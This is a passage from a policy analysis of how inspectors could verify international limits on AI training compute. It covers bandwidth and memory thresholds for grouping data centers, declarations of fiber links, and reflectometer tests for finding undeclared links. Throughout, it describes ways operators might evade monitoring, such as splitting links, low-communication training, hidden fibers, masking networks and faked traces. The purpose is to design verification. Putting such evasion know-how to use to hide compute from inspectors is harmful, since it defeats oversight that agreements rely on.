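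The link threshold matters less when the size limit is lower. With a limit of 10²⁰ operations per second, whether a building with 40,000 accelerators is reportable can depend on its links. With a limit of 16 H100s, every real AI data center is covered on its own, so the link threshold affects only whether small rooms full of chips escape monitoring and which buildings inspectors should suspect of working on the same run.

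### Five buildings in a chain

Suppose an operator has five buildings, A to E, with 25,000 accelerators each. The links between them carry 800 gigabits per second from A to B, 200 from B to C, 40 from C to D, and 1 from D to E. As in the opening example, an agreement forbids runs on more than 60,000 chips.

| Threshold | Sites | Accelerators in the largest site |
|---|---|---|
| Over 300 Gbit/s | A+B, C, D, E | 50,000 |
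| Over 100 Gbit/s | A+B+C, D, E | 75,000 |
| Over 25 Gbit/s | A+B+C+D, E | 100,000 |

No site is large enough to break the limit at the 300-gigabit threshold, but lowering the threshold to 100 gigabits produces one that is, without any change to the buildings. Building D joins the site at 25 gigabits, even though its fastest link has only a twentieth of the capacity of the link between A and B. Building E joins only when the threshold falls below 1 gigabit.

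Suppose the operator replaces the 800-gigabit link with eight links of 100 gigabits each. If inspectors test each link separately, none is over 100 gigabits, so A and B become separate sites at both the 100 and 300 thresholds. They can still exchange as much data as before. The change might cost the operator almost nothing, since a large link normally consists of many wavelengths. An honest operator could reasonably count each wavelength as a link. The US texts don't say whether their figures apply to each link or to the total.

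The smallest total capacity that would have to be cut to separate two buildings completely is a better measure than the sum of the links between them. If traffic from A to B takes eight routes through eight different switching stations, with 100 gigabits on each, adding up the direct links misses it. The smallest cut is 800 gigabits however the operator arranges the routes. This measure also groups buildings consistently. If the smallest cuts between A and B and between B and C both exceed the threshold, so does the one between A and C, because any cut that separates A from C also separates B from one of them.

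Scher and colleagues add up the bandwidth between all hosts in a set of chips, so many slow connections can together exceed the threshold of 25 gigabits. This method would still miss most of the set-ups that Rahman simulated for a run of 10²⁵ operations. If each site has one internet connection, 34 sites with 100 megabits each add up to 3.4 gigabits, and 16 sites with 1 gigabit each add up to 16. Only the most expensive set-up, with 3,082 sites at 10 megabits each, exceeds the threshold. Larger runs can exceed it too. To match the computation that went into Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simulated operator needs 625 sites, which at 100 megabits each add up to 62.5 gigabits. The draft treaty also forbids governments from breaking up or reassigning chips to stop a set of them from counting as a covered cluster, but inspectors would still have to show that this was the purpose.

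### Why no threshold is right

An ordinary training run that splits its data between two large sites exceeds all three thresholds, since it needs about a terabit per second in the earlier example. The run that put successive layers at different sites needed 210 gigabits per second, so a link built just for that run would exceed a threshold of 100 gigabits per second but not one of 300. Low-communication training falls below all three thresholds, since the same model needed only 2.7 gigabits per second with 4-bit values and perhaps 147 megabits per second with sparse updates.

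Lowering the threshold far enough to catch these runs would make the rule useless. The average American internet connection downloads at 310 megabits per second, according to April 2026 figures cited by Rahman, so a threshold of 100 megabits would include ordinary households. Because the rule also groups buildings that are connected only through other buildings, everything with such a connection to a carrier would count as part of the same site, which would include most of the internet.

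Higher thresholds have a milder form of this problem. Two unrelated companies may each have a 400-gigabit connection to the same internet exchange, a building where networks meet. If the exchange counts as a linked building, the companies are one site at any threshold below 400 gigabits. Excluding all buildings without accelerators would avoid that, but then an operator could split a site by placing a switching room between its buildings, and a building that held only the syncer of a Decoupled DiLoCo run would not be counted. A workable rule probably has to count connections that pass through a relay serving one operator but not those that pass through a network serving the public, which already requires judging who controls what.

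A fixed threshold also treats large and small sites unequally, because the rate a run needs grows with the computing power at each site. With the same 400 trillion useful operations per second for each accelerator as before, and 4 million tokens per step, a site of 16 accelerators that synchronizes after every step sends about 4.3 gigabits per second. Two such sites could therefore train together without any of the DiLoCo methods and stay far below 25 gigabits per second. With low-communication training, they need even less. In Rahman's simulation, two sites of 16 H100s each, with 100 megabits per second and $1.6 million of hardware, exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations within two years. A threshold proportional to the number of chips would fit the problem better, but none of the three texts has one.

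### Conditions other than capacity

The draft treaty's third test, whether chips are networked to perform workloads together, covers a distributed run at any speed. MIRI points out that the draft therefore already forbade distributed training, but that this doesn't make the ban enforceable. If inspectors found one small site out of many, its operator could deny that the site was part of anything larger.

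The test is also circular when inspectors use it to draw a perimeter, because they would have to know what the machines are doing before they could decide which ones to monitor. The result may also change from week to week, since an operator can add a building to a run for a month and then use it for something else. It is unclear how the test applies to data centers on three continents that serve the same model and share the load. The test seems more useful after inspectors have found evidence, as legal grounds for extending the perimeter to a building that the capacity rule left out.

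Another option is to group buildings under common control, meaning that the same operator owns them, leases them or directs the work done in them. This would let inspectors use a low capacity threshold without including unrelated businesses. In the chain of five, building E would join the others despite its 1-gigabit link.

Common control is a poor test by itself. It would make a large cloud company one site with buildings around the world, which no team could inspect as a unit. Separate owners can also train a model together, as the participants in Covenant-72B did over the public internet. The difficulty is worst between rival states. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes that the operator may be a government acting together with all its domestic companies. Under that assumption, common control would join every data center in the country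 into one site. Control probably works best in combination with link capacity, with a much lower capacity threshold for joining two buildings if they have the same operator than if they have different operators.

### The memory threshold

Rahman's proposal makes it harder for a site to be useful while staying small enough to escape monitoring, and it does this without defining which small sites belong together.

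In DiLoCo-type training, each site normally holds a complete copy of the model, so its memory limits how large the model can be. The draft treaty originally measured clusters only by computing power (see *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). An operator could therefore get more memory while staying under the limit by using older chips that have more memory relative to their computing power. Fifty Nvidia A100s have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. Rahman proposed covering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory, and Scher and colleagues have since added the 1,280-gigabyte limit to the treaty text.

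Rahman estimates that the limit reduces the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An operator who wants a better model has to train the small one for much longer or spread each copy over several sites, which means sending intermediate results over slow links. Reaching the same quality takes about five times as many sites. MIRI's summary from April 2026 says the limit nearly doubles the cost, while Rahman's full paper gives an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

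Rahman's results suggest that the effect depends on the speed of the links. For 10²⁵ operations at 100 megabits per second, the cheapest set-up uses 34 sites with 2,304 gigabytes of memory each, which the new limit rules out. At 300 megabits and at 1 gigabit, the cheapest set-ups already use sites with exactly 1,280 gigabytes, so the limit adds nothing to their cost, though they train a smaller model, with 91 billion parameters instead of 160 billion. The memory limit therefore constrains operators with slow connections most, but a site with half a million dollars' worth of chips can presumably get a fast one.

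The measure places little burden on everyone else, since a standard server with eight GPUs has 640 gigabytes, half the limit. Rahman rates it as moderately effective against both states and private groups, mainly because more sites require more purchases and staff and create more chances for someone to report the operation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onward rather than relying on finding the data centers, because distributed training will let many data centers act as one. If inspectors know where nearly every chip is, a mistake about which buildings form a site is less serious, since they at least know that the buildings exist.

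### One joint perimeter or separate islands

Once inspectors have decided that buildings A, B and C count as one site, they can draw one perimeter around all three or a separate perimeter around each. A separately enclosed unit is often called an "island".

A joint perimeter encloses the links from A to B and from B to C. Inspectors monitor only the links that leave the group, which are the 40-gigabit link to D and the buildings' connections to the outside world. They don't have to monitor the gradients that pass between the buildings, which are by far the largest stream and among the operator's most sensitive data. Cankaya writes that monitoring training requires either a perimeter that may be as large as the whole cluster used for the run, or taps on very fast links inside that cluster. For clusters that only answer users, the perimeter can be as small as a pod of a few hundred accelerators.

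A joint perimeter also encloses the fiber between the buildings, so inspectors have to make sure that nobody has attached another building to it. They can walk the route on a campus, but the fiber between Wisconsin and Atlanta runs for roughly 700 miles, with amplifiers at intervals and perhaps other companies' equipment.

With islands, inspectors do not need to trust the route between buildings, because every link crosses two perimeters and they monitor both ends. One version relies on slow connections between islands. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and an external connection fast enough for the text of answers but too slow for gradients. The draft treaty would let its technical body impose such limits.

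Whether a speed limit can separate serving users from training depends on how compactly the operator sends tokens and training updates. If each of the island's 128 chips produces 1,000 tokens per second, and each token travels with the 200 bytes of packaging that Cankaya and colleagues assumed, the island sends about 205 megabits per second. Low-communication training on the same chips, with 100 local steps, 4-bit values and 4 million tokens per step, needs only about 85 megabits per second, so a limit that allows serving would also allow training. If the operator strips the packaging and sends about 4 bytes per token, serving needs only about 4 megabits per second, and a limit between 4 and 85 could separate the two. Sparse updates would narrow that gap by reducing training traffic.

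A speed limit of this kind would also stop any legitimate training run that spans several buildings. A commenter on Cankaya's post asked whether the proposal would forbid training across data centers, since inspectors couldn't be sure that data sent from one to another wasn't also reaching unmonitored machines. The commenter suggested installing taps at every authorized data center and requiring the hashes of what leaves one to match the hashes of what enters the next.

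If every hash recorded at A's exit appears at B's entrance, and vice versa, nobody has altered the data or inserted anything on the way. Matching hashes wouldn't reveal a passive copy, because a splitter on the fiber could send the same signal to a third building while B still received everything. That building could collect the model's weights and use them by itself. To contribute to the run, however, it would have to send results back, which would arrive at A or B as data that no authorized site had sent.

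Exact matching is also hard to maintain because real networks lose and repeat some packets, so the two sides would need to agree on a tolerance. On an 800-gigabit link, a tolerance of one part in a thousand allows a discrepancy of 800 megabits per second, more than five times what the sparse run needs. Another commenter raised a similar objection to the whole system, that an operator could keep its cheating within the normal rate of false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore the alarms.

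Cankaya called training across data centers a "tricky edge case", because the data rates are extreme and the links are hard to secure, but expected larger clusters would probably make it unnecessary. That seems optimistic, since Meta already trains across buildings and Microsoft has connected data centers in two states for such training. If an operator insisted on training across data centers, Cankaya proposed treating each cluster separately and requiring that its declared work fully explain its traffic. Inspectors would put passive taps on all the fibers but record only random samples, so the operator could never predict which link they would check or when.

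Inspectors need only a modest number of samples. If a share p of the traffic is undeclared, n random samples include at least some of it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A hidden stream of 2.7 gigabits per second on a full 800-gigabit link is about 0.34% of the traffic, so about 890 samples would catch some of it with 95% probability. This assumes that inspectors recognize undeclared data whenever they sample it. That may be the hardest part for training, since another commenter noted that each step depends on all the earlier ones, which rules out checking isolated samples with little computation. Cankaya suggested starting with clusters that serve users, and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

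Inspectors can group buildings one way for counting and another way for monitoring. They could count the accelerators in A, B and C together when they check the limit of 60,000, and still put taps at the edge of each building. For buildings on one campus, a joint perimeter is probably cheaper and less intrusive for the operator. Separate perimeters make more sense where the fiber crosses a border or runs through a carrier's equipment, because inspectors can guard the two ends of the fiber but not its route.

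## What the operator declares about its links and leases

To draw a network perimeter, inspectors need a list of links, and the operator has to supply the first version. Once the operator has signed the list, any link missing from it is a violation, even if no one can show what the link carried.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already collects a similar list for undersea cables. Under the FCC's *Filing Manual for Section 43.82 Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026), companies with capacity on a cable between the United States and another country report every March how much they held on the previous December 31. They report whether they own the capacity or hold it under long-term rights or a lease, and how much of it is lit (ready for use) or unlit. A company officer certifies the figures, the company keeps supporting records for three years, and a false report can lead to prosecution.

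An AI agreement could copy these rules but would need a different reporting form. The FCC asks for net figures, so a company that leases 800 gigabits per second from one carrier and leases the same amount to another reports zero leased capacity. The FCC also asks for one total per cable, but inspectors need to know which building each fiber goes to.

### What an entry contains

A declaration for a data center could start with every point where a cable comes through the wall, then list the fiber pairs in each cable and the wavelengths on each pair. For the link to the second town in the opening example, an entry with invented details might look like this:

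| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry point | North vault, duct 3 |
| Cable | 24 strands (12 pairs) |
| Far end | Data hall in the second town, same operator, 81 km of fiber |
| Route | Highway corridor; detailed map available on site |
| Owner and lessee | Carrier owns the cable; operator leases pairs 1 and 2 until 2031 |
| Pair 1 | Lit, two wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s |
| Pair 2 | Dark, seals at both ends |
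| Pairs 3–12 | Not leased; end in the carrier's splice tray |
| Equipment at each end | Make, model and serial numbers; four card slots, two in use |
| Lit capacity | 1.6 Tbit/s each way |
| Potential capacity | 102 Tbit/s on the leased pairs, 614 Tbit/s on the whole cable |
| Next planned change | None within 90 days |

The far end of a link is the building where the fiber next connects to equipment, which may not be the data's final destination. If that building only relays data, it needs its own entries, and inspectors can follow the chain of links. If the same agreement covers both ends, inspectors will have two entries for each link and can compare them.

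The entry should include the ten unleased pairs because the carrier could lease them to the operator later without digging a trench. The potential capacity assumes that each pair carries 64 wavelengths of 800 gigabits per second, which Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* treats as standard. On that assumption, the two leased pairs could carry 64 times their lit capacity.

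The declaration should include small links too. Data centers often have a separate management connection, through which engineers reach the routers when the main network is down, as well as backup lines, mobile modems, rooftop radios or satellite dishes. These links carry far less than an 800-gigabit wavelength, but a participant in Covenant-72B needed only about 13 megabits per second out and 240 in, on average. The FCC definition of a circuit would be a good starting point, since it covers cable, satellite, wire and radio. It also counts a carrier's guarantee of a certain speed between two points, even without a dedicated channel.

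### Notice of changes

An annual snapshot like the FCC's would miss a link that an operator opened in January and closed in November. Epoch AI assumes that a very large training run takes 100 days, which fits between two snapshots. Lumen, a large US carrier, advertises installation of a new wavelength within 20 business days, and an operator that already controls the fiber may only have to plug in a card. So operators would have to give notice before they switch on a new link or upgrade the equipment on an existing one.

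Operators can't always give advance notice of route changes. Under its standard lease terms, *Dark Fiber* (2022), Verizon may relocate fiber and aims to repair a cut within 14 hours. Nobody would want such a repair to wait for inspectors. A license agreement from the City of Hawthorne (2025) has a company move its fiber temporarily onto city poles or into other conduit because the city is redeveloping the land. In such cases, reporting the change within a few days seems reasonable. An operator's declared route may be out of date because its carrier hasn't yet told it about a change.

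The FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) requires cable licensees to keep important information about themselves current. The FCC also raised the idea of requiring notice when a licensee's address or coordinates change or a cable system is retired.

### How operators obtain long-distance fiber

An operator can get fiber to a distant site in four ways, which leave different records.

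| Arrangement | Who owns the glass | Who lights it | Who normally knows the lit capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own cable | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Long-term right of use | Carrier | Operator | Operator |
| Dark fiber lease | Carrier | Operator | Operator |
| Rented wavelength | Carrier | Carrier | Carrier and operator |

In the first three cases, outsiders may have good records of the optical fiber and where it ends, but not of how much data it carries.

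An operator that owns its cable usually still needs permission to cross other people's land. A highway corridor contract from the Indiana Department of Transportation includes an exhibit describing the conduit, cable and amplification equipment that the network operator installs. If an operator bought cable second-hand, as Microsoft did for part of its AI network, older permits may still be in the previous owner's name.

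A long-term right is usually an *indefeasible right of use*, or IRU. The FCC defines it as one in which the holder pays up front for the whole term, such as 5, 10 or 20 years or the remaining life of the asset. The *Long Haul IRU Agreement* (2000) between Level 3 and Savvis gave Savvis, an internet company, exclusive use of identified fibers for 20 years, along with space in Level 3's amplifier huts and copies of the test results. An exhibit lists the end points and the number of fibers. But Level 3 could freely change the route between those points and obtain parts of it from other companies, so the carrier named in the contract doesn't necessarily own every stretch of the cable. Qwest's *IRU Agreement* (1997) has more detailed exhibits, with route maps and a list of sites for signal-regeneration equipment.

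These records can change hands during the contract. According to Lumen's *Form 10-K* (2026), Lumen bought Qwest in 2011 and Level 3 in 2017, so requests for either company's files should presumably go to Lumen. The word "owner" can also be ambiguous. Under an FCC rule quoted in a decision of the Third Circuit, a US appeals court, fiber that a competitor holds from the established local carrier under an IRU doesn't count as that carrier's fiber. A declaration should therefore name both the company that has title to the cable and the company that has the right to use it.

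A dark fiber lease resembles an IRU but is usually paid monthly. Verizon's order form includes an estimated route and length, and the label on each fiber identifies its far end. Verizon also gives the customer electronic traces from a reflectometer, an instrument that sends a light pulse down the glass and times the echoes. The customer may not sublet the fiber or let anyone else connect equipment to it, and Verizon can ask for information to verify this. Other carriers keep similar records. For instance, the form in the *ASR Dark Fiber Transport Ordering Guide* (2025) has fields for the number of fiber pairs and a location code.

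The carrier knows most about a rented wavelength because it supplies the transmission equipment. In one of the two versions Fidium sells, Fidium places its own optical node at each end of the circuit. It therefore knows the speed it provides, and an operator that wants a higher speed has to ask for it.

Inspectors can't assume that a telecommunications regulator has copies of all this. IMLA (2020), an association of municipal lawyers, argues that leasing dark fiber isn't a telecommunications service under US law because nothing is transmitted, and that the fiber is just property. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Is Dark Fiber a Regulated Service?* (2014) cites an FCC finding that such leases do fall within the agency's jurisdiction, partly because the provider still owns and maintains the fiber. Either way, the FCC's capacity reports cover only undersea cables to foreign countries, so they would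 contain nothing about a fiber from Wisconsin to Atlanta.

### Why declared capacity can mislead

Inspectors can't tell how quickly two sites can exchange model updates from a declared capacity in gigabits per second alone, because the speed also depends on how much the operator compresses the updates. Reddy (2026) worked this out for a single wavelength in *A Link Budget for Learning What Multi Datacenter Training Needs*. The study simulates DiLoCo training at four sites that exchange updates through a central hub, over a fiber link with an amplifier every 80 kilometers.

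Over 1,000 kilometers, one wavelength carries about 830 gigabits per second, or 52 billion 16-bit values. Sending an update for the 671-billion-parameter model at that rate takes about 13 seconds, which is too slow for ordinary training with 10-second steps, though a second wavelength would make it fast enough. At 5 bits per value, one wavelength carries 158 billion values per second, and the update takes about 4 seconds. If the sites then exchange updates only every 100 steps, the link is busy for about 4 seconds in every 1,000. The operator could truthfully declare 830 gigabits per second in each of these single-wavelength cases.

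Reddy chose 5 bits per value after training a very small network, with 22,000 parameters, to completion eight times per setting. Final error rose by 0.4% with 5 bits and by 1.8% with 4. In a separate test on a language model with 70 million parameters, 1 bit per value did no visible harm early in training. The same method failed on the small network when training ran to the end. Reddy concludes that the real requirement is between 1 and 5 bits. At 1 bit, the 671-billion-value update would take about one second.

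These training results are weak evidence about large models because everything is simulated, the error-correction and signal-drift settings are assumptions, and the language model is nearly ten thousand times smaller than the example and far from fully trained. The estimate of how much the fiber can carry looks firmer. In a 2025 trial, Lumen and the equipment maker Ciena sent 1.2 terabits per second on a single wavelength over 3,050 kilometers, although they used special low-loss fiber.

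Inspectors shouldn't dismiss a backup or radio link for being too unreliable for commercial service. Engineers normally design long-distance links to work 99.999% of the time, but in Reddy's small test, missing 2% of the exchanges had no clear effect on the result.

Capacity figures also go out of date. Verizon's dark fiber terms give no capacity, since the customer supplies the equipment, and their test limits are for wavelengths of 10 and 100 gigabits per second. In Reddy's simulation, a wavelength carries about 830 gigabits per second on the same general type of fiber. An operator that copies a capacity from an old contract or test report could understate it by a factor of eight or more without intending to deceive anyone.

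### Unused fiber

Nearly every long-distance cable contains unused, or "dark", fiber, because adding fiber costs far less than burying the cable. Epoch AI estimates that installing cable underground costs about $53,000 per kilometer, while each additional pair of fibers costs about $57 per kilometer. A builder that expects any growth will install far more pairs than it needs. Dark fiber is therefore not a sign of cheating, but inspectors still have to know about it, because an operator can use it to multiply a link's capacity without any construction outside the building.

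Inspectors could put a tamper-evident seal on the connectors of each dark pair. They would need to see the whole cable between the wall and the sealed panel, or someone could connect to the fiber before it reaches the panel. Seals will also break for innocent reasons. Verizon, for example, may disconnect a fiber at the customer's building to test it, or send light through a dark one. The carrier or operator would have to announce such work so that inspectors could watch it or reseal the fiber afterward.

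The alternative is to limit the equipment at the ends of the link, which also works on fiber already in use. In the specimen entry, the terminal has four slots, two of which hold 800-gigabit cards. Filling all four with these cards would give 3.2 terabits per second, and sealing the two empty slots holds the link at 1.6. But replacing the two cards with 1.2-terabit ones would raise the link to 2.4 terabits with the seals intact, so the agreement has to fix the card model as well as the number of cards.

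These measures probably matter most on short links. An operator can light a dark pair over 80 kilometers by installing equipment at the two ends. Over 1,000 kilometers, it also needs amplifiers in about a dozen huts along the route, which takes time and involves other companies. At either distance, holding a link to one 800-gigabit wavelength would stop an ordinary split run of the 671-billion-parameter model, which needs about 1.07 terabits per second. But that limit would still leave roughly 300 times the capacity the same run would need if it used 100 local steps and 4-bit values.

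The FCC now regulates equipment at the ends of undersea cables, though its concern is who controls the equipment, not how much data passes through it. Its 2025 rules bar licensees from new leases that would let a company under a foreign adversary's control install, own or manage such equipment on a cable landing in the United States. In June 2026 the FCC also required the equipment's owners and operators to have licenses. INCOMPAS (2026), a telecommunications trade association, objected that the agency should first finish its survey of who owns this equipment, and that cable licensees shouldn't have to police other companies' compliance. AI operators could likewise object to being responsible for a carrier's equipment, which is a good reason to get declarations from carriers directly.

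### The networks that join AI campuses today

Microsoft says its dedicated AI network connects the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites to earlier generations of AI supercomputers, and that it can shift different kinds of work among the sites. Inspectors who looked only at the newest buildings would miss part of the system. Inspectors would also have trouble relying on a declared purpose for each link, since the purpose may change from week to week.

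A declaration has to specify whether it uses fiber miles or route miles. In the trade, a fiber mile usually means one mile of one strand, while a route mile counts each mile of cable once, however many strands it contains. Microsoft says it added over 120,000 "fiber miles" across the United States in a year, which could be as little as 420 miles of cable with 288 strands. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported this as 120,000 miles of cable at the Atlanta facility. Lumen's 340,000 miles are route miles.

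Other networks vary in how much their builders have disclosed. The network that Deaton describes will eventually connect five data centers over 3,400 kilometers, with a total capacity of more than 138 terabits per second. It is separate from the builder's national research network. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA trained the 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 across data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. It split the exchanges between the data centers into chunks and sent them while computation continued. NVIDIA has also proposed adding support for such training to its standard communication software, which *Multicluster training* takes as a sign that the technique is becoming mainstream.

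Carriers build much of this capacity. Lightwave's *Lumen further cements its AI networking presence* reports that Lumen has signed nearly $13 billion of deals for custom private networks. Lumen's files may therefore be as useful to inspectors as the AI companies' own.

Epoch AI's 2025 design shows how much larger such networks could become. It places 23 data centers, with 10 gigawatts of power in total, near gas power plants in the eastern United States and joins them in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Together they would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, synchronizing after every step, about every 5 seconds. To limit the delay to 5%, neighboring sites would need 6 petabits per second in each direction, which takes about 120 fiber pairs. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer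 large single campuses until they run out of power, because a distributed system is harder to build and run.

A declaration of 240 fiber pairs at every site would be hard to overlook. But if low-communication training worked at this scale, which nobody has shown, synchronizing only every 100 steps and sending 4-bit values would reduce the average traffic between neighboring sites to about 0.6 terabits per second, and one wavelength could carry that.

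Software can make these physical connections harder to recognize in an operator's own documents. *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026; separate from Meta's similarly named work) emulated a training network spanning two data centers. It wrapped local network traffic inside ordinary internet packets, so machines at both sites appeared to be on one local network, and spread traffic over several equally good paths. The emulation ran in software containers, not on real long-distance fiber, but its techniques are already common in cloud computing. An operator's network diagram could therefore show one local network where there are two sites and several cables. Inspectors should ask the operator to declare the physical links and treat the diagram as a supplement.

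### What disclosure costs

A competitor could learn a lot from a complete declaration. The capacity between two campuses suggests how large a training run the operator is planning, and a new fiber lease may reveal a future site before the company announces it. Planned capacity is especially sensitive. In 2020, the FCC required undersea cable operators to report the capacity they intended to have two years later, but it abolished that report in 2025. Inspectors would find such plans useful, though 90 days' notice of a new link would probably meet most of their needs.

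The operator can keep prices and other business terms secret, because inspectors don't need them. FiberLight's *Dark Fiber Lease and Colocation Product Rider* (2023) lets a customer visit the carrier's offices to examine the permits, drawings and agreements behind its fiber, with confidential business terms removed. Level 3 and Savvis filed the confidential parts of their contract with the Securities and Exchange Commission separately from the public version. Companies that file capacity reports can ask the FCC to keep them confidential, and have to justify this only if someone requests the data. But the FCC's *Annual Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026) allows the agency to share confidential figures with Homeland Security, the State Department and a national security review committee without telling the company first. An operator might accept this from its own government, but would be unlikely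 to accept it from inspectors who report to a rival government.

Disclosing cable routes is a security problem as well as a commercial one. A map of the fiber between AI campuses, with every amplifier hut marked, would help anyone who wanted to cut or tap the cables. Storing many such maps in one place would make them a target for hackers. The FCC notes that attackers tied to China broke into at least eight US communications companies in the Salt Typhoon espionage campaign.

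The operator could tell inspectors each link's entry points, far end, fiber count and equipment, but keep the detailed route map at its own office. It would give them a hash of the map in advance, so that if they later had grounds to see the map, they could check that it was the same one. This works best when each building has its own perimeter, because inspectors need the map to check the route inside a joint perimeter.

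## Finding links that were not declared

An operator can usually prove that a declared link exists by showing it to inspectors, but proving that there are no others takes many kinds of evidence and, at the extreme, a search of every place where one could be. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. The search also gets harder as electronics shrink, because inspectors have to account for the large cables and rule out every other device in the building that could send a signal out. Someone could also bring in a new device after the search, perhaps even with a small drone.

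To deal with undeclared links, inspectors start from the declarations, which are limited in number and make claims they can check. They also look for omissions and contradictions in those declarations. Finally, they use any necessary input that exists in a known quantity to limit what a hidden link could serve. For example, if inspectors can confirm that declared work used 95% of a site's computing power, a hidden link can serve at most the remaining 5%, however fast it is.

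That last check may take years to develop for training, so inspectors still have to look for undeclared links. The design by Cankaya and colleagues puts a tap on every wire that leaves the data center, which is possible only if every wire has been found.

### Cables that enter the building

Inspectors would probably start outside the building. They would open the surrounding vaults and manholes, follow each duct to the wall, and list every cable that comes through. Then they would compare this list with the declaration. The specimen entry lists one 24-strand cable in duct 3 of the north vault, so a second cable there would need an explanation. This step needs little equipment and should find most innocent omissions, such as a forgotten old backup line.

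MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out that a bare optical fiber is less than a millimeter thick and can run inside almost any solid object. Inspectors therefore have to treat power conduits, water pipes and drains as possible cable entries, as well as the telecommunications ducts. Checking all of these still won't reveal a fiber that builders cast into a floor slab. Ordinary cable locators don't help much, because they detect metal and many optical cables contain none.

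Next, inspectors follow every fiber in every cable to its end. Four of the 24 strands in the specimen entry belong to the operator's two leased pairs, and the other 20 should stop in the carrier's splice tray. Labels are weak evidence because the people who run the building can print new ones. For a better test, one inspector sends a pattern of flashes, chosen on the spot, into one end of the fiber while a colleague at the declared far end writes down what arrives. If the patterns match, the fiber goes where the operator said. The test can't rule out a device along the way that splits off some of the light, and it requires access to both ends.

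### Testing a fiber with reflected light

An *optical time-domain reflectometer* tests a fiber from one end only, as *Linearized Bregman Iterations for Automatic Optical Fiber Fault Analysis* (2018) explains. The instrument fires a short pulse of laser light into the glass. Small impurities scatter a little of the light back along the whole length of the fiber, about a ten-millionth of it per meter according to *Monitoring of Optical Networks Using Correlation-Aided Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2023). Connectors and bare fiber ends reflect much more. The instrument records how much light comes back, and when. Light that returns after a time t comes from a distance

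d = c·t / (2n),

where c is the speed of light in a vacuum and n is the refractive index of the glass, about 1.47. The 2 is there because the light travels out and back. If the last reflection arrives after 0.794 milliseconds, the fiber is 81 kilometers long, as in the specimen entry.

On the display, or "trace", the returning light fades steadily with distance. Breaks, tight bends and poor splices appear as sudden drops. Connectors also produce a peak. The trace shows only noise beyond the end of the fiber.

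Inspectors can use a fiber's length to check where the operator says it ends. The fiber in a cable is about 1% longer than the cable, according to the Fiber Optic Association's *Optical Time Domain Reflectometer (OTDR)*. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) reports that long-distance US conduits are 20% longer than the straight line between their ends at the median, and 28% longer at the 95th percentile. So 81 kilometers of fiber is about 80 kilometers of cable, which typically ends about 67 kilometers away in a straight line. If the declared building were only 30 kilometers away, the operator would have to explain the extra length. If the fiber stopped after 3 kilometers, inspectors would look for a junction or another building there.

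A trace can miss things for several reasons. The outgoing pulse overloads the receiver and hides the first stretch of fiber, so technicians attach an extra length of cable in front. A good splice may lose too little light to appear. At a typical loss of 0.2 decibels per kilometer, light from the far end of an 80-kilometer fiber comes back about 1,600 times fainter than light from the near end. A longer pulse extends the range by returning more light, but it blurs together features that are close to each other. A 10-nanosecond pulse can separate two joints about a meter apart, while a 10-microsecond pulse can separate only joints about a kilometer apart.

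Laboratory instruments do much better. *High-Spatial-Resolution Optical Correlation-Domain Reflectometry with 100-km Measurement Range* (2025) reports a method that located connection points along about 100 kilometers of fiber to within 19 centimeters, in 20 seconds. When the researchers attached 25 centimeters of extra fiber to the far end, they could see both ends of the added piece. However, the method locates reflections, so it could miss a good splice, which hardly reflects. It also couldn't cover a 1,000-kilometer route in one measurement, because amplifiers normally pass light in one direction only and block the returning light. Inspectors would need to test each 80-kilometer section separately or use more specialized equipment.

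The operator may not want to interrupt a link for a test. *A Low-Frequency Tone Sweep Method for in-Service Fault Location* (2016) describes a way to locate faults while the fiber carries traffic, but a strong reflection from the fiber's end can hide a weaker fault.

False alarms are common too. Light that bounces between two connectors creates "ghosts", which look like extra connectors farther along. The Fiber Optic Association tells of a tester who rejected a 40-meter cable because the trace seemed to show an 80-meter cable broken in the middle. The "break" was the cable's actual end, and the apparent end at 80 meters was a ghost. In a case from Electrical Contractor's *Ghosts and Goblins*, traces showed every fiber in an 8,000-foot cable along a rail line ending at 4,500 feet. The technicians went to that spot and found nothing wrong. An odd trace is a good reason to go and look, but inspectors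 shouldn't accuse anyone because of it.

Traces are most useful for comparison. Inspectors can store one for every fiber on their first visit and repeat the measurement on later visits. A new drop or a different length means that someone has worked on the fiber. The trace also jumps up or down where two different types of fiber meet, even if the splice is perfect, because one type scatters more light than the other. Technicians average measurements from both ends to cancel this effect, but inspectors would want to keep the separate readings, since an unexpected change of fiber type suggests that someone has added a piece.

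Inspectors should also make the measurements themselves, because traces can be faked. The Fiber Optic Association's *OTDR fake traces* (2023) includes an expert's assessment of a trace that turned out to come from a simulator. The noise was too regular, the distance range was a round number of kilometers, and the number of averaged pulses was exactly the same from both ends. A state with more at stake would presumably produce a more convincing fake.

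The reflectometer's biggest limitation is that someone has to plug it into a fiber. It can reveal a great deal about that fiber, but inspectors can only use it on fibers they have already found.

### Equipment and building plans

Every fiber that carries data needs a *transceiver* at each end, a module that turns electrical signals into light and back. Inspectors can therefore also look for undeclared links by counting ports and transceivers and checking where each one leads. The operator's network software can list them in seconds, but the operator controls that software, so inspectors need to compare the list with the actual machines.

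Inspectors can often learn more from the transceivers' model numbers than from how many there are. Most links inside a data center run for a few hundred meters, or a couple of kilometers at most. An 80-kilometer transceiver costs more and has little use there, so inspectors would want to know what each one is for. Spare long-distance modules in a storeroom may be innocent, but the declaration should list them.

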